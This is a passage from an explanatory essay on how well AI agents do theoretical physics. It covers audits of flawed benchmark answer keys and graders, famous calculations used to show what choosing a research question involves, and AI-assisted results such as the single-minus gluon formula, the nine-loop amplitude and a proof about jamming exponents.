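In other cases the question is fine and the key is wrong. In one HLE-Physics problem, an observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees from both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4. The key gives −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1.

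The right answer follows from a rule of special relativity. All observers agree on the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) / [(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)].

For the first observer, all the angles are equal, so the value is 1. For the second, 1 − cos θ₁₂ is 1 and 1 − cos θ₂₃ is 1 + √2/2. The required fraction is therefore 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which was the model's answer. The PhD student who reviewed the problem found that its author had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step.

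Graders can also make more trivial errors, such as rejecting an answer that equals the key's but is written differently. For the tension in a rope around three balls, GPT-5.6-Sol gave P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and PHYBench's key gave √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. PHYBench's grader measures how much one expression would have to change to look like the other, and it gave the model no credit. TheoPhysEval avoids this problem by asking for numbers.

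After the audit, the team retested all three models with a better grader and with the faulty questions removed or repaired. The scores are averages over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and are averages over five.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
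| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

### How far to trust the audit

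The figure of 12 real errors makes the model look more reliable than it was. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, the reviewers saw a question only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed it five times in a row, so they never saw the questions it failed only some of the time. They also put every case with a faulty question or key in the first category, even if the model's physics was wrong as well. The corrected scores better reflect how often it failed. On HLE-Physics, more than a fifth of its attempts were unsuccessful even after the corrections.

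Of the 250 cases, 196 had two reviewers, who chose different categories in 56. A third review settled these. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, but in 22 cases one reviewer thought the model was at fault and the other did not. If all 22 had gone against the model, there would have been at most 34 real errors instead of 12, which is still only 14% of the rejected answers. The reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced both reviewers of a case in the same direction.

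The first four benchmarks in the table are one-sided in the same way as TheoPhysEval, because the team looked for faults only in questions that the model had apparently failed, and then removed the faulty ones. On UGPhysics, for example, 78 of 100 answers had been marked correct in the run used for the audit. Removing 18 faulty questions raises the score to 78 out of 82, or 95%, even if nothing else changes. Ansari and colleagues point out that the removed questions were not simply too hard for the model, which had often solved them correctly. But faulty questions stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the key.

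CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because experts reviewed all 50 of its questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. The team used the same grader before and after, so the rise in the score from 61% to 87% came from the repairs.

The model also made mistakes that better marking cannot remove. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions in the corrected sets on which GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded at most once in four attempts. In one, it found the three numbers it was asked to add (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it reasoned from the centre of mass of the fragments' landing points. The fragments may land at different times, so those points do not describe the system at any one moment. The weaker agents made a similar mistake on the Page time problem.

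### Why CritPt gave such low scores

CritPt is the most useful comparison for TheoPhysEval because both aim to test research-level calculation but give very different results. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026), one of the leaders of the Yale audit, notes that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32% on CritPt and that Astra did no better. Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval the following month.

Physicists created CritPt in 2025 to test whether models could handle the kind of problems a beginning researcher might work on. At the time, they clearly could not. GPT-5, then the best model, solved about 5% of the full problems by itself and about 10% with coding tools. The models of early 2025 also failed most of the research-level problems in TPBench, another theoretical physics benchmark from that year, which has 57 problems in high-energy physics and cosmology ranging from undergraduate to research level.

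CritPt's problems may be harder than TheoPhysEval's, but the audit suggests that difficulty is not the main reason. Chandra and colleagues also compared the two collections by eye and thought their own problems were more advanced on average, though they are not neutral judges.

The Yale team had enough specialists to review 56 of CritPt's 70 problems. The specialists found faults in 21, often a missing convention. One problem asks for the lowest energy of a honeycomb lattice of quantum spins, but does not say how to write the spins in the energy formula. Physicists commonly use two conventions, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialists repaired 19 of the faulty problems by adding what was missing and removed the other two.

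But these repairs explain only a small part of the change. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems in their original wording, by the Yale team's marking. The choice of 56 problems can't explain the change either. A score of 32.3% on 70 problems is an average of 22.6 correct answers. Even if all of those had been among the 56, the score on the 56 would have been only 40%. The Yale team counted an average of 46 correct answers on those 56, so the two evaluations must have differed on at least 23 problems.

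The software around the model, called a harness, may account for some of this, since the Yale team ran GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex with tools. Another harness, Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, is built for theoretical physics and raised Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's CritPt score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% in the Yale evaluation even without tools.

The remaining possibility is that the official key contains wrong answers or the official grader rejects right ones, as PHYBench's grader did. Ansari and colleagues think that differences in evaluation explain most of the gap, but they could not test this directly because CritPt's answers and the results for individual problems are not public.

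CritPt's designers have a good reason to keep their official answers secret, since secrecy keeps them out of training data. They could also fairly object that the audit has not shown any of those answers to be wrong. The Yale team replaced the key with answers its own experts derived, usually one expert per problem. The experts could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. An expert who relied too heavily on a model could have put the model's mistake into the new key.

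A difference of 23 problems would require many such mistakes, and Anthropic's separate audit also found serious faults. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Anthropic has an interest in high scores, and it used a different model and a different grader, so this is not an exact confirmation. Still, the score of about 32% probably reflects the marking more than the models' ability in physics. CritPt's designers could settle the question by letting an outside group compare the official key with the Yale answers under a confidentiality agreement.

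### What a score can show when the key has errors

The effect of a faulty key is easy to calculate if we assume that the agent and the key make their mistakes independently. Let a be the share of problems that the agent solves correctly, e the share of wrong answers in the key, and m the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. The expected score is

S = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em.

The first term covers problems that the AI and the answer key both get right. The second covers problems on which they give the same wrong answer, and it is normally tiny. With a = 0.98, e = 0.10 and m close to zero, the score is 88%, which is about what Astra scored at first.

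Errors in a key therefore mostly lower scores. A high score is hard to get by accident, because the agent has to reach the same number as the key on problem after problem. A low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may be weak, the key may be wrong, the questions may be incomplete or the grader may not recognise equivalent formulas. The only way to find out is to look at the answers the grader rejected.

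Errors in the answer key mattered much less when models were weak. If 10% of the key is wrong and an agent solves 10% of the problems, then for every right answer rejected because of a key error, 81 wrong answers are rejected by a correct key. If the agent solves 98%, right answers rejected because of key errors outnumber wrong answers rejected by a correct key by more than five to one. In 2025, benchmark designers could assume that a disagreement was the model's error and seldom be mistaken. With a model like Astra, it makes more sense to check the key first.

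Errors at this rate also make it impossible to rank the best systems by small differences. Astra's lead of three problems over Opus, for example, is smaller than the number of answers the experts probably corrected. A new benchmark for the strongest models would need at least two people to solve each problem independently before it was used to test any model, which would double the work for contributors who already spent a day or more.

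Even with error-free answer keys, these benchmarks would not test research. Ansari and colleagues also gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of harness that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than they had in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

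## Choosing a question and turning it into a calculation

The agents in TheoPhysEval started work only after a physicist had chosen a question, simplified it and made sure it had an answer. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why agents can match world experts at calculation without having made a breakthrough of their own. The problem a theorist starts with often turns out to be too hard, and a good theorist then switches to a related problem that is simpler but just as interesting. In the organisers' experience, current agents are not good at making such switches. When asked to propose new problems, the agents also dwell on details that a physicist might find dull.

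Chandra and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet hand an agent a major physics problem and expect it to find the solution alone. But they base both observations on their own work and on conversations, and TheoPhysEval could not test either one. They write that they cannot quantify the observations and that other researchers may have had different experiences. They also make no prediction about future systems.

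Two famous calculations show what this step of discovery involves.

### Laughlin's wavefunction

In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard discovered the fractional quantum Hall effect by cooling a thin layer of electrons inside a semiconductor to near absolute zero and putting it in a strong magnetic field. When a current runs along such a layer, a voltage develops across it. The ratio of this voltage to the current, the Hall resistance, normally rises steadily with the field. In their experiment it stayed at 3h/e² over a range of fields, where h is Planck's constant and e is the electron's charge. Physicists could already explain similar plateaus at h/e², h/(2e²) and so on by treating each electron separately, but the factor of three had to come from the electrons' repulsion for one another.

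Robert Laughlin explained the new plateau in 1983. He ignored the thickness of the layer, the impurities in it and the individual atoms of the crystal, and he assumed a magnetic field so strong that every electron stays in the lowest energy level. This level has a fixed number of states, all with the same energy, and at the plateau the electrons fill a third of them. How the electrons arrange themselves then depends only on the repulsion between them.

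That problem is still too hard to solve directly. Thirty electrons can occupy ninety states in about 7 × 10²³ ways. The usual method starts from electrons that ignore each other and adds the repulsion as a small correction, but it fails here because all the arrangements start with the same energy. Laughlin instead guessed the wavefunction, a formula whose squared size gives the probability of each arrangement:

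Ψ = ∏ (zⱼ − zₖ)^m × exp(−Σ |zⱼ|²/4ℓ²).

The product runs over all pairs of electrons, z = x + iy is an electron's position in the layer, and ℓ is a length that depends on the field. Ψ is close to zero whenever two electrons are close together, which keeps their repulsion energy low. Swapping two electrons must reverse the sign of Ψ, so m has to be odd.

With N electrons, the highest power of any one z in the product is m(N − 1). Each power from zero to m(N − 1) corresponds to one state in the lowest level, so the N electrons spread over m(N − 1) + 1 states. For large N, the fraction of states filled is therefore about 1/m, or one third when m = 3.

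The rest was calculation. Laughlin noticed that the probabilities have the same form as those for a two-dimensional gas of charged particles. Physicists already knew how to handle such a gas, and he used this to find the energy. For three electrons, his formula overlapped with the exact numerical solution by more than 99%. He also worked out that a disturbance in this state can carry a third of an electron's charge, and experimenters found such charges in the 1990s.

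A TheoPhysEval problem might give the formula and ask for the energy per electron at m = 3. Guessing the formula was harder because there is no standard procedure for deriving it from the repulsion between electrons, and some physicists suspected that the electrons had instead frozen into a crystal. However, Laughlin had already studied three electrons numerically, so he could test a candidate formula against those results.

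### Wilson and Fisher's 3.99 dimensions

At 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres, water reaches its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Close to this point, patches of denser and thinner fluid form at every size up to a maximum, ξ, which grows as

ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν),

where T is the temperature and T_c its critical value. The critical exponent ν is the same for very different fluids, and even for some magnets. Measurements put it at about 0.63, so coming ten times closer to the critical temperature makes the largest patches about 4.3 times as big. The older theory, which replaced each molecule's surroundings with an average, predicted ν = 1/2, or a factor of 3.2.

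Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher improved on this in 1972. They left out the molecules and kept only a smoothly varying quantity, such as the density, and a number u that measures how strongly its fluctuations affect one another. This simplified problem is still too hard in three dimensions, because u is not small near the critical point. But fluctuations matter less as the number of dimensions rises, and above four dimensions the older theory gives the right exponent. Wilson and Fisher therefore worked in 4 − ε dimensions, where u is small if ε is. The equations still make sense in a fractional number of dimensions, such as the 3.99 in their paper's title, although no real material has one.

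The calculation tracks how the description of the system changes as one zooms out. Let l be the logarithm of the zoom factor and t the distance from the critical temperature. To lowest order, and with u in suitable units,

du/dl = εu − 3u² and dt/dl = (2 − u)t.

Zooming out drives u towards ε/3, where the first equation gives no further change. From then on, t grows as e^((2 − ε/3)l). When t reaches about 1, the largest patches have shrunk to the smallest scale in the description, so the zoom factor at that point measures how big they were to begin with. This gives

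ν = 1/(2 − ε/3) ≈ 1/2 + ε/12.

Setting ε = 1 for three dimensions gives ν = 0.583, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between the old prediction of 0.5 and the measured 0.63. The next term in the series, 7ε²/162, raises the result to 0.627.

Students now do the first-order calculation as an exercise. The hard part was seeing that a question about water becomes manageable in a number of dimensions that no real system has, and then being willing to set ε = 1 in a method that assumes ε is small. Chandra and colleagues find that agents are bad at this kind of switch to a simpler problem. Laughlin's simplifications took similar judgement, and *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) lists judging which approximations to make among the skills that physics requires and language models lack.

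Neither case would be a fair test of AI now, because the answers are in every model's training data. Both cases are also successes picked with hindsight. Physicists have forgotten most of the guesses that failed, which makes good judgement look more reliable than it was.

### Reproducing and extending published work

*PHYRD*, released in October 2026 by a team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tests whether models can handle changes to the assumptions of a known result. In its 63 "Reproduce" problems, the model is given the conditions of a published result and must derive it. The other 43, called "Discover" problems, change something in a published paper, such as a symmetry or a boundary condition, and the model must work out what follows.

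Most problems have four or five parts. A part earns credit only if the conclusion, the derivation and the conditions under which the conclusion holds are all correct. A problem counts as solved only if every part earns credit. This is stricter than the marking in TheoPhysEval. The five models did not include Astra.

Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 of the 63 problems in Reproduce (68%), DeepSeek v4 Pro 41, GLM-5.2 34, Qwen3.7-Max 33 and Kimi K2.6 31. Of the 133 answers that were not fully correct, 78 had only one part wrong.

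On Discover, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of the 43 problems without tools and 34 with them. With tools, DeepSeek's score rose from 24 to 33, Qwen's from 8 to 17, and Kimi's by six, while GLM's fell from 14 to 13. The best model therefore did at least as well at extending results as at reproducing them, although the two sets of problems differ in subject and probably in difficulty.

Tools helped mainly with calculation. In the 209 pairs of answers the team compared, the number of parts with calculation errors fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them, but the number with conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. The models with tools could also reason for longer, so the tools may not account for all of the change.

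Models never have to choose a question in Discover. One problem, adapted from a paper on waves in layered materials, is about a matrix with two pairs of eigenvalues. Certain quantities stay finite when one pair merges by itself, but not when both pairs merge at the same point. The problem's writer had already identified the second case as the interesting one, and the problem supplies the matrix, lists what to derive and includes a warning not to assume that the rule for one pair holds for both.

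Flaws in the benchmark may also explain some of the failures, as on the older benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited. Their audit did not cover PHYRD, which came later.

### Is choosing the question the only obstacle?

Agents seem to lack more than the ability to choose questions, because they solve few open problems even when people have already chosen the problems and stated them clearly. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 such problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, each with background and a summary of earlier progress. Four AI models judged the answers without reference solutions. By their judgment, Astra, the best of the seven systems tested, solved 14.0% on average.

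This is far below Astra's score on TheoPhysEval, so solving hard problems is probably an obstacle too. The comparison is rough because the AI judges may have been too lenient or too strict, and some of the problems may be far beyond anyone's current methods. An open problem may also need the kind of reformulation that Wilson and Fisher found, and then failing to solve it is partly a failure at the earlier step. Even so, if the judges were right, 14% of the 82 problems is eleven or twelve that nobody had solved before.

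### Agents that decide what to calculate

*QuantumMatterExplorer* (Nys, Jreissaty and Carrasquilla, 2026) gives an agent more freedom in how it turns a question into a calculation. The agent receives a Hamiltonian, the formula for the energy of a quantum system, and a range of values for its parameters. It must then map the system's phases, much as a chart of water shows the temperatures and pressures at which it is ice, liquid or steam. The agent decides what to measure in its simulations, where to look more closely and whether a result is only an artefact of simulating a small system.

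The hardest test was a chain of quantum spins whose phase diagram physicists had published only recently. The agent identified three candidate phases within eight hours, without any hint about what to expect, and its results broadly agreed with the published diagram. But Nys and colleagues had supplied the question, a four-stage search plan and written advice on how experts explore phase diagrams. The agent revised its plan as results came in, so agents can change direction to some extent, but it never had to replace its question with a better one.

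Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, let AI propose the question as well. Their system, AI-Mandel, used OpenAI's o4-mini, which is much older than Astra. For each idea, the system received the abstracts of three random quantum physics papers and two concepts that nobody had yet combined but that a forecasting program rated as promising. One agent proposed an idea, and two others checked whether it was new and feasible and sent it back if it wasn't. Another agent translated accepted ideas into instructions for PyTheus, a program that designs experiments that use light.

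AI-Mandel produced 187 accepted ideas, and 184 of them led to a working design. Arlt and colleagues picked the seven designs they found most interesting and developed two into separate papers. One idea was a way to swap the quantum states of two distant particles of light without first sharing entanglement between them. While analysing the design, the physicists realised that it contained a new form of quantum teleportation, which AI-Mandel had not identified.

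This is good evidence that AI can propose questions worth a physicist's time. The physicists chose about one idea in 27 for the final list, and they think many of the others could become papers or student projects. But they were judging their own system, knew where the ideas came from and had no human ideas to compare them with. PyTheus also made the next step much easier, because any idea it accepts is already a calculation.

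The description of physicist Steve Hsu's podcast episode, Manifold's *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* (2025), credits GPT-5 with the main idea of a quantum field theory paper that Physics Letters B accepted. This is Hsu's own account of a single paper. In other projects a person picks the problem. Nathaniel Craig did so for a particle physics paper, and *AI and Chiral Fermions* reports that Astra supplied rigorous proofs for it.

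### How experts rate AI's questions

The closest thing to a measurement of taste comes from computer science. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested models by giving them the earlier work behind a recent paper and asking for five research questions. It then paired the best of GPT-5.5's five with the question the recent paper had addressed. Two experts, who did not know which was which, judged 50 such pairs by how non-obvious the questions were. One expert preferred the recent paper's question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%.

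The experts described many of the AI questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers, which resembles Chandra and colleagues' complaint about dull detail. But the two experts agreed in only 60% of cases. The test was also harder for GPT-5.5 than a comparison with typical human questions would have been, because the human questions came from published papers in the most-cited tenth of their field.

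*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that was more favourable to AI. Si and colleagues (2024) collected human and AI proposals on seven topics in language processing. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the AI proposals as more novel and found no significant difference in feasibility. However, the organisers had chosen the topics, and a proposal can look novel without producing a useful result.

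Physicists have offered mostly opinion on whether AI can choose good research questions. Physics World reported in March 2026 that a panel broadly agreed that the human part of physics is taste, creativity or asking good questions. One speaker, Ginsberg, argued that language models give the consensus response to hard questions, whereas physicists do their best work when they depart from it.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on part of this claim, though not from physics. The researchers asked 26 models for hypotheses about puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The simpler chat models converged on similar ideas, while models that reason before answering produced as wide a range as the papers' human authors. However, every model was less likely than the human authors to propose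 that an expected effect does not exist, and a wide range of ideas may still contain few good ones.

### Can AI learn taste?

Agents may be able to learn taste from physicists' past choices, even if they lack it now. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period. Given only the titles, abstracts and dates, a model had to predict which paper had more citations. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed.

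One model predicted which physics papers would become popular with 64.4% accuracy before training and 81.2% after. It reached 83.3% on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, so it had not simply memorised which ones became popular. GPT-5.4 already scored 77.4% on the main physics set without this training.

This shows that AI can learn something about what physicists find useful. But citations also depend on fashion, and an abstract describes finished work, whereas a theorist must choose a question before anyone knows whether the calculation will succeed. Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas, and other language models preferred its ideas to the untrained version's about four times in five. But the AI judges in the computer science experiment had reached the opposite conclusion from the experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82%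 of cases.

Bao and colleagues used human judgements instead. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings of AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, and a model trained on these ratings predicted their preferences better than fellow reviewers did. This is stronger evidence that a model can learn scientists' preferences, but those preferences were cautious. How likely a hypothesis was to be true affected scientists' willingness to pursue it more than twice as strongly as its novelty did, and they favoured ideas that resembled their own. A model trained on such preferences might well have given a low rating to Wilson and Fisher's idea of working in 3.99 dimensions.

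### Can many cheap attempts replace taste?

An agent might need little taste if it could try thousands of questions and keep the few that work. This could succeed on a problem like Laughlin's, where a program could test many candidate formulas against the exact solution for three electrons. It is a matter of opinion whether such a search would have found his formula if it weren't already known.

The approach depends on how well someone can filter the results. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is worth pursuing, and that a filter accepts 81% of the good ideas and rejects 81% of the others. (The 81% comes from Tong and colleagues' physics result, although choosing between two papers is a different task.) Out of a hundred ideas, the filter would accept 0.8 good ones and 19 bad ones on average, so about one in 24 of the accepted ideas would be good. If a calculation were enough to check each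 idea, checking 24 would cost about $56 at Astra's average cost of $2.33 in TheoPhysEval. If each took a physicist a week, checking 24 would take almost half a year.

A calculation can also show that an idea works without showing that it is important. With AI-Mandel, the calculations eliminated only three ideas, and the physicists had to pick the most promising designs themselves.

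## Research calculations done with AI

In 2026 physicists published several new results that depended on a long or intricate calculation by an AI system. People chose the question each time, so these results show what AI can do when it does not have to judge which questions are worth pursuing.

### A formula for gluon scattering

To predict what happens when particles collide, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome. The standard method is to draw every possible Feynman diagram, a sketch of one way the particles can interact, and add up a term for each. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but the terms sometimes combine into a very short answer. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for certain collisions involving any number of gluons,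 the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

Their formula applies when exactly two gluons have negative helicity, meaning that their spin points against their direction of motion, and the rest have positive helicity. If only one is negative, the textbook answer is zero. Each of the n gluons contributes a polarisation vector, which must be multiplied by either another polarisation vector or a momentum. Physicists can usually choose the vectors so that all the products between them vanish. A nonzero term would then need n momenta, one for each vector, but a diagram without closed loops contains at most n − 2.

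In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this argument. Physicists write the momentum of a massless particle as a product of two pairs of numbers, λ and λ̃. For particles i and j, the quantity ⟨ij⟩ is zero when their λs are parallel, and [ij] is zero when their λ̃s are parallel. In ordinary spacetime, λ determines the direction of λ̃, so both quantities are zero when the two particles move in the same direction, and neither is zero otherwise. In what Guevara and colleagues call the half-collinear regime, ⟨ij⟩ is zero for every pair but [ij] need not be. The argument then fails because the convenient choice of vectors involves dividing by zero.

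This regime requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no experiment can produce such a collision. Theorists care about it because short formulas for amplitudes have often led to better methods of calculation.

### From six gluons to any number

The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The answers depend only on the signs s(i, j), which are +1 when [ij] is positive and −1 when it is negative. The three-gluon amplitude is a single sign, the four-gluon amplitude has two terms, the five-gluon amplitude has eight and the six-gluon amplitude has 32. The physicists could not find a simpler form. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), they had also tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, but Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, said it "just fumbled".

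In January 2026 Strominger tried again at the invitation of his former student Alex Lupsasca, who had joined OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how people and models divided the work. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the amplitudes in the special case where one gluon comes in and all the others go out. The 32 terms became a product of four factors. From this and the smaller cases, the model guessed a formula for any number n of gluons:

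A = ∏ ½[s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)], where m runs from 2 to n − 1.

Here s(1, 2…m) is the sign for gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. For four gluons the formula is ½[s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × ½[s(3, 4) + s(1, 23)]. Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the amplitude is also 1, 0 or −1. It is zero if the two signs in any factor differ.

A pattern that holds in a few small cases can fail in larger ones. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, then two, three, four and five points divide the circle into 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31. The gluon formula therefore needed a proof. An internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

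The proof starts from a recursion that builds large amplitudes out of smaller pieces. It adds up a term for every way of splitting the list of outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. Six outgoing gluons, for example, can be split in 32 ways. Each group of two or more contributes a product of factors, and each factor is zero or nonzero depending on how the average momentum on one side of a cut compares with the average on the other. The product is nonzero only if all these comparisons go the same way. But together they add up to a variance, which is positive, so at least one goes the other way and makes the product zero. Only the split in which every gluon is alone remains, and rewriting its term gives the formula.

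The physicists spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. One of their tests was the soft theorem, which states how an amplitude must change when one gluon's energy goes to zero. When that gluon is the last in the list, the n-gluon amplitude must become the amplitude for n − 1 gluons times a known factor. The formula satisfies this because its last factor is exactly the known one, and its other factors make up the formula for n − 1 gluons.

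### How much of the gluon result was AI's?

Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that this was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to research amplitudes, was less impressed. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), on his blog 4 gravitons, he compared the 12-hour run to what an unusually bright student might contribute in several months. He thought that ordinary mathematical software could have simplified the amplitudes and that the general formula was easy to guess afterwards. He was more interested in the beginning of the proof, which uses ideas from time-ordered perturbation theory, an old-fashioned method that none of the authors is known for using.

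Von Hippel could not say more precisely how much the AI contributed because the authors had not published the prompts or the output. The AI's share depends largely on whether somebody told the internal model to concentrate on the case with one incoming gluon, because choosing that case was an important step.

The physicists themselves found that the amplitude can be nonzero. Anthropic (2026), which competes with OpenAI, considered this the main result and thought the paper would have been interesting even without the short formula. Vasily Sotnikov, commenting on von Hippel's post, doubted that the finding would surprise specialists, because the three-gluon amplitude was already known to be nonzero for essentially the same reason. He thought the formula was new, however, and would interest them.

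Other results followed within weeks. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the finding to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI says in *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) that GPT-5.2 Pro helped, and this time Lupsasca published a transcript of the chat. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) uses the gluon formula in a more symmetric theory. The formula may also help with a puzzle about a restricted theory of gluons. The theory's classical equations have many complicated solutions, although nearly all its tree amplitudes seemed to be zero.

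### Nine loops

Von Hippel wanted to see AI do something he knew from experience was hard. On August 7, in 4 gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), he challenged AI companies to solve one of several open problems with the computing power an academic could afford. One was to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory. Theorists use this theory, a simplified relative of the theory of gluons, to try out methods.

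A loop is a closed path in a Feynman diagram. In a diagram without loops, the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles determine the momentum along every line. Any amount of momentum can circulate around a loop, so the calculation must add up all the possibilities. Momentum in spacetime has four components, so a nine-loop diagram involves an integral over 36 variables. Each extra loop makes the prediction more precise, but the work typically grows exponentially or faster. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, according to 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily.

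Lance Dixon, a physicist at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory, and his colleagues have extended the calculation of this amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. They use a method called the bootstrap, which avoids the diagrams. They know what type of function the answer must be, and they can encode any function of this type as a sum of words in an alphabet of nine letters. For example, the product log x · log y corresponds to xy + yx.

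At L loops, each word has 2L letters. There are 9¹⁶ possible words at eight loops (about 1.9 × 10¹⁵) and 81 times as many at nine. Physical rules exclude most of the possibilities. One rule allows only three of the nine letters at the start of a word. Another fixes how the amplitude must behave when two of the particles become parallel. The researchers apply such rules until only one function is left.

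Two physicists at Anthropic read von Hippel's challenge and gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1, which was already on sale. Von Hippel announced the result on September 25 in a guest post on the company's site, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). The physicists described the problem in one prompt, then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude worked for several days. It followed the bootstrap method by two separate routes, and the results agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. One part of the answer has 30 billion terms when written out, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026).

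The agreement makes an error in either route unlikely, but it would not reveal a mistake in rules that both routes shared. Dixon's independent verification and the public files are therefore important. According to 新智元, Dixon said most theorists he knew had accepted that language models would change physics some day but did not know when, and that for him the day was September 1.

Von Hippel, in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), judged that Claude had followed "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". He had wrongly expected nine loops to need either a great deal of computing power or a new technique. He put the total computing cost at about $1,000, at least 90% of which was for the language model, so the calculation itself cost no more than about $100. Another group obtained most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI. Claude had therefore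 done the work of the few specialists who could have written the program, rather than overcoming a computing limit.

Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post, and he had not seen the logs of the run. He noted that other scientists could soon try similar problems on the same model, which would expose any exaggeration. Physicists gained one more term in a series whose general pattern they hope to find. The nine-loop calculation does not directly describe real particles, because the theory is simplified.

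### An identity about jammed spheres

If you pour steel balls into a jar and shake it, they eventually lock into a disordered packing that can carry a load, which physicists call jamming. Close to the jamming point, small gaps between neighbouring balls become more common as the gap size h shrinks, in proportion to h^(−α). Weak contact forces become rarer as the force f shrinks, in proportion to f^θ. The exponents α and θ are very similar in packings of different dimensions, so theorists can calculate them in infinitely many dimensions, where the equations are simplest.

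In 2014, a group including Giorgio Parisi, who later shared a Nobel Prize, and Francesco Zamponi calculated that α = 0.41269 and θ = 0.42311. Matthieu Wyart and colleagues had separately argued that α = 1/(2 + θ), because a jammed packing is only just mechanically stable. Using the calculated θ in this formula gives 1/2.42311 = 0.41269, which matches the calculated α. The 2014 theory derives α and θ from three other exponents, a, b and c, and the agreement is exact if a + b = 1. The calculated values of a and b, 0.29213 and 0.70787, add up to 1, but the group could not prove that they must.

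In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, Parisi and Zamponi (2026) proved the conjectured identity with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. They first had the model study the equations numerically and write a C++ program to test the conjecture to high precision. They asked for a proof only at the end of the 40-prompt conversation. They write that the model "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us".

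The proof concerns two functions in the theory. One of them, f(t), falls from 1 to 0 as t increases. The other, p(t), is positive because it comes from a probability. Multiplying the equation for p by a third function and integrating gives a true statement for almost any choice of that function, though seldom a useful one. The proof uses f(1 − f). Most of the terms then cancel, leaving

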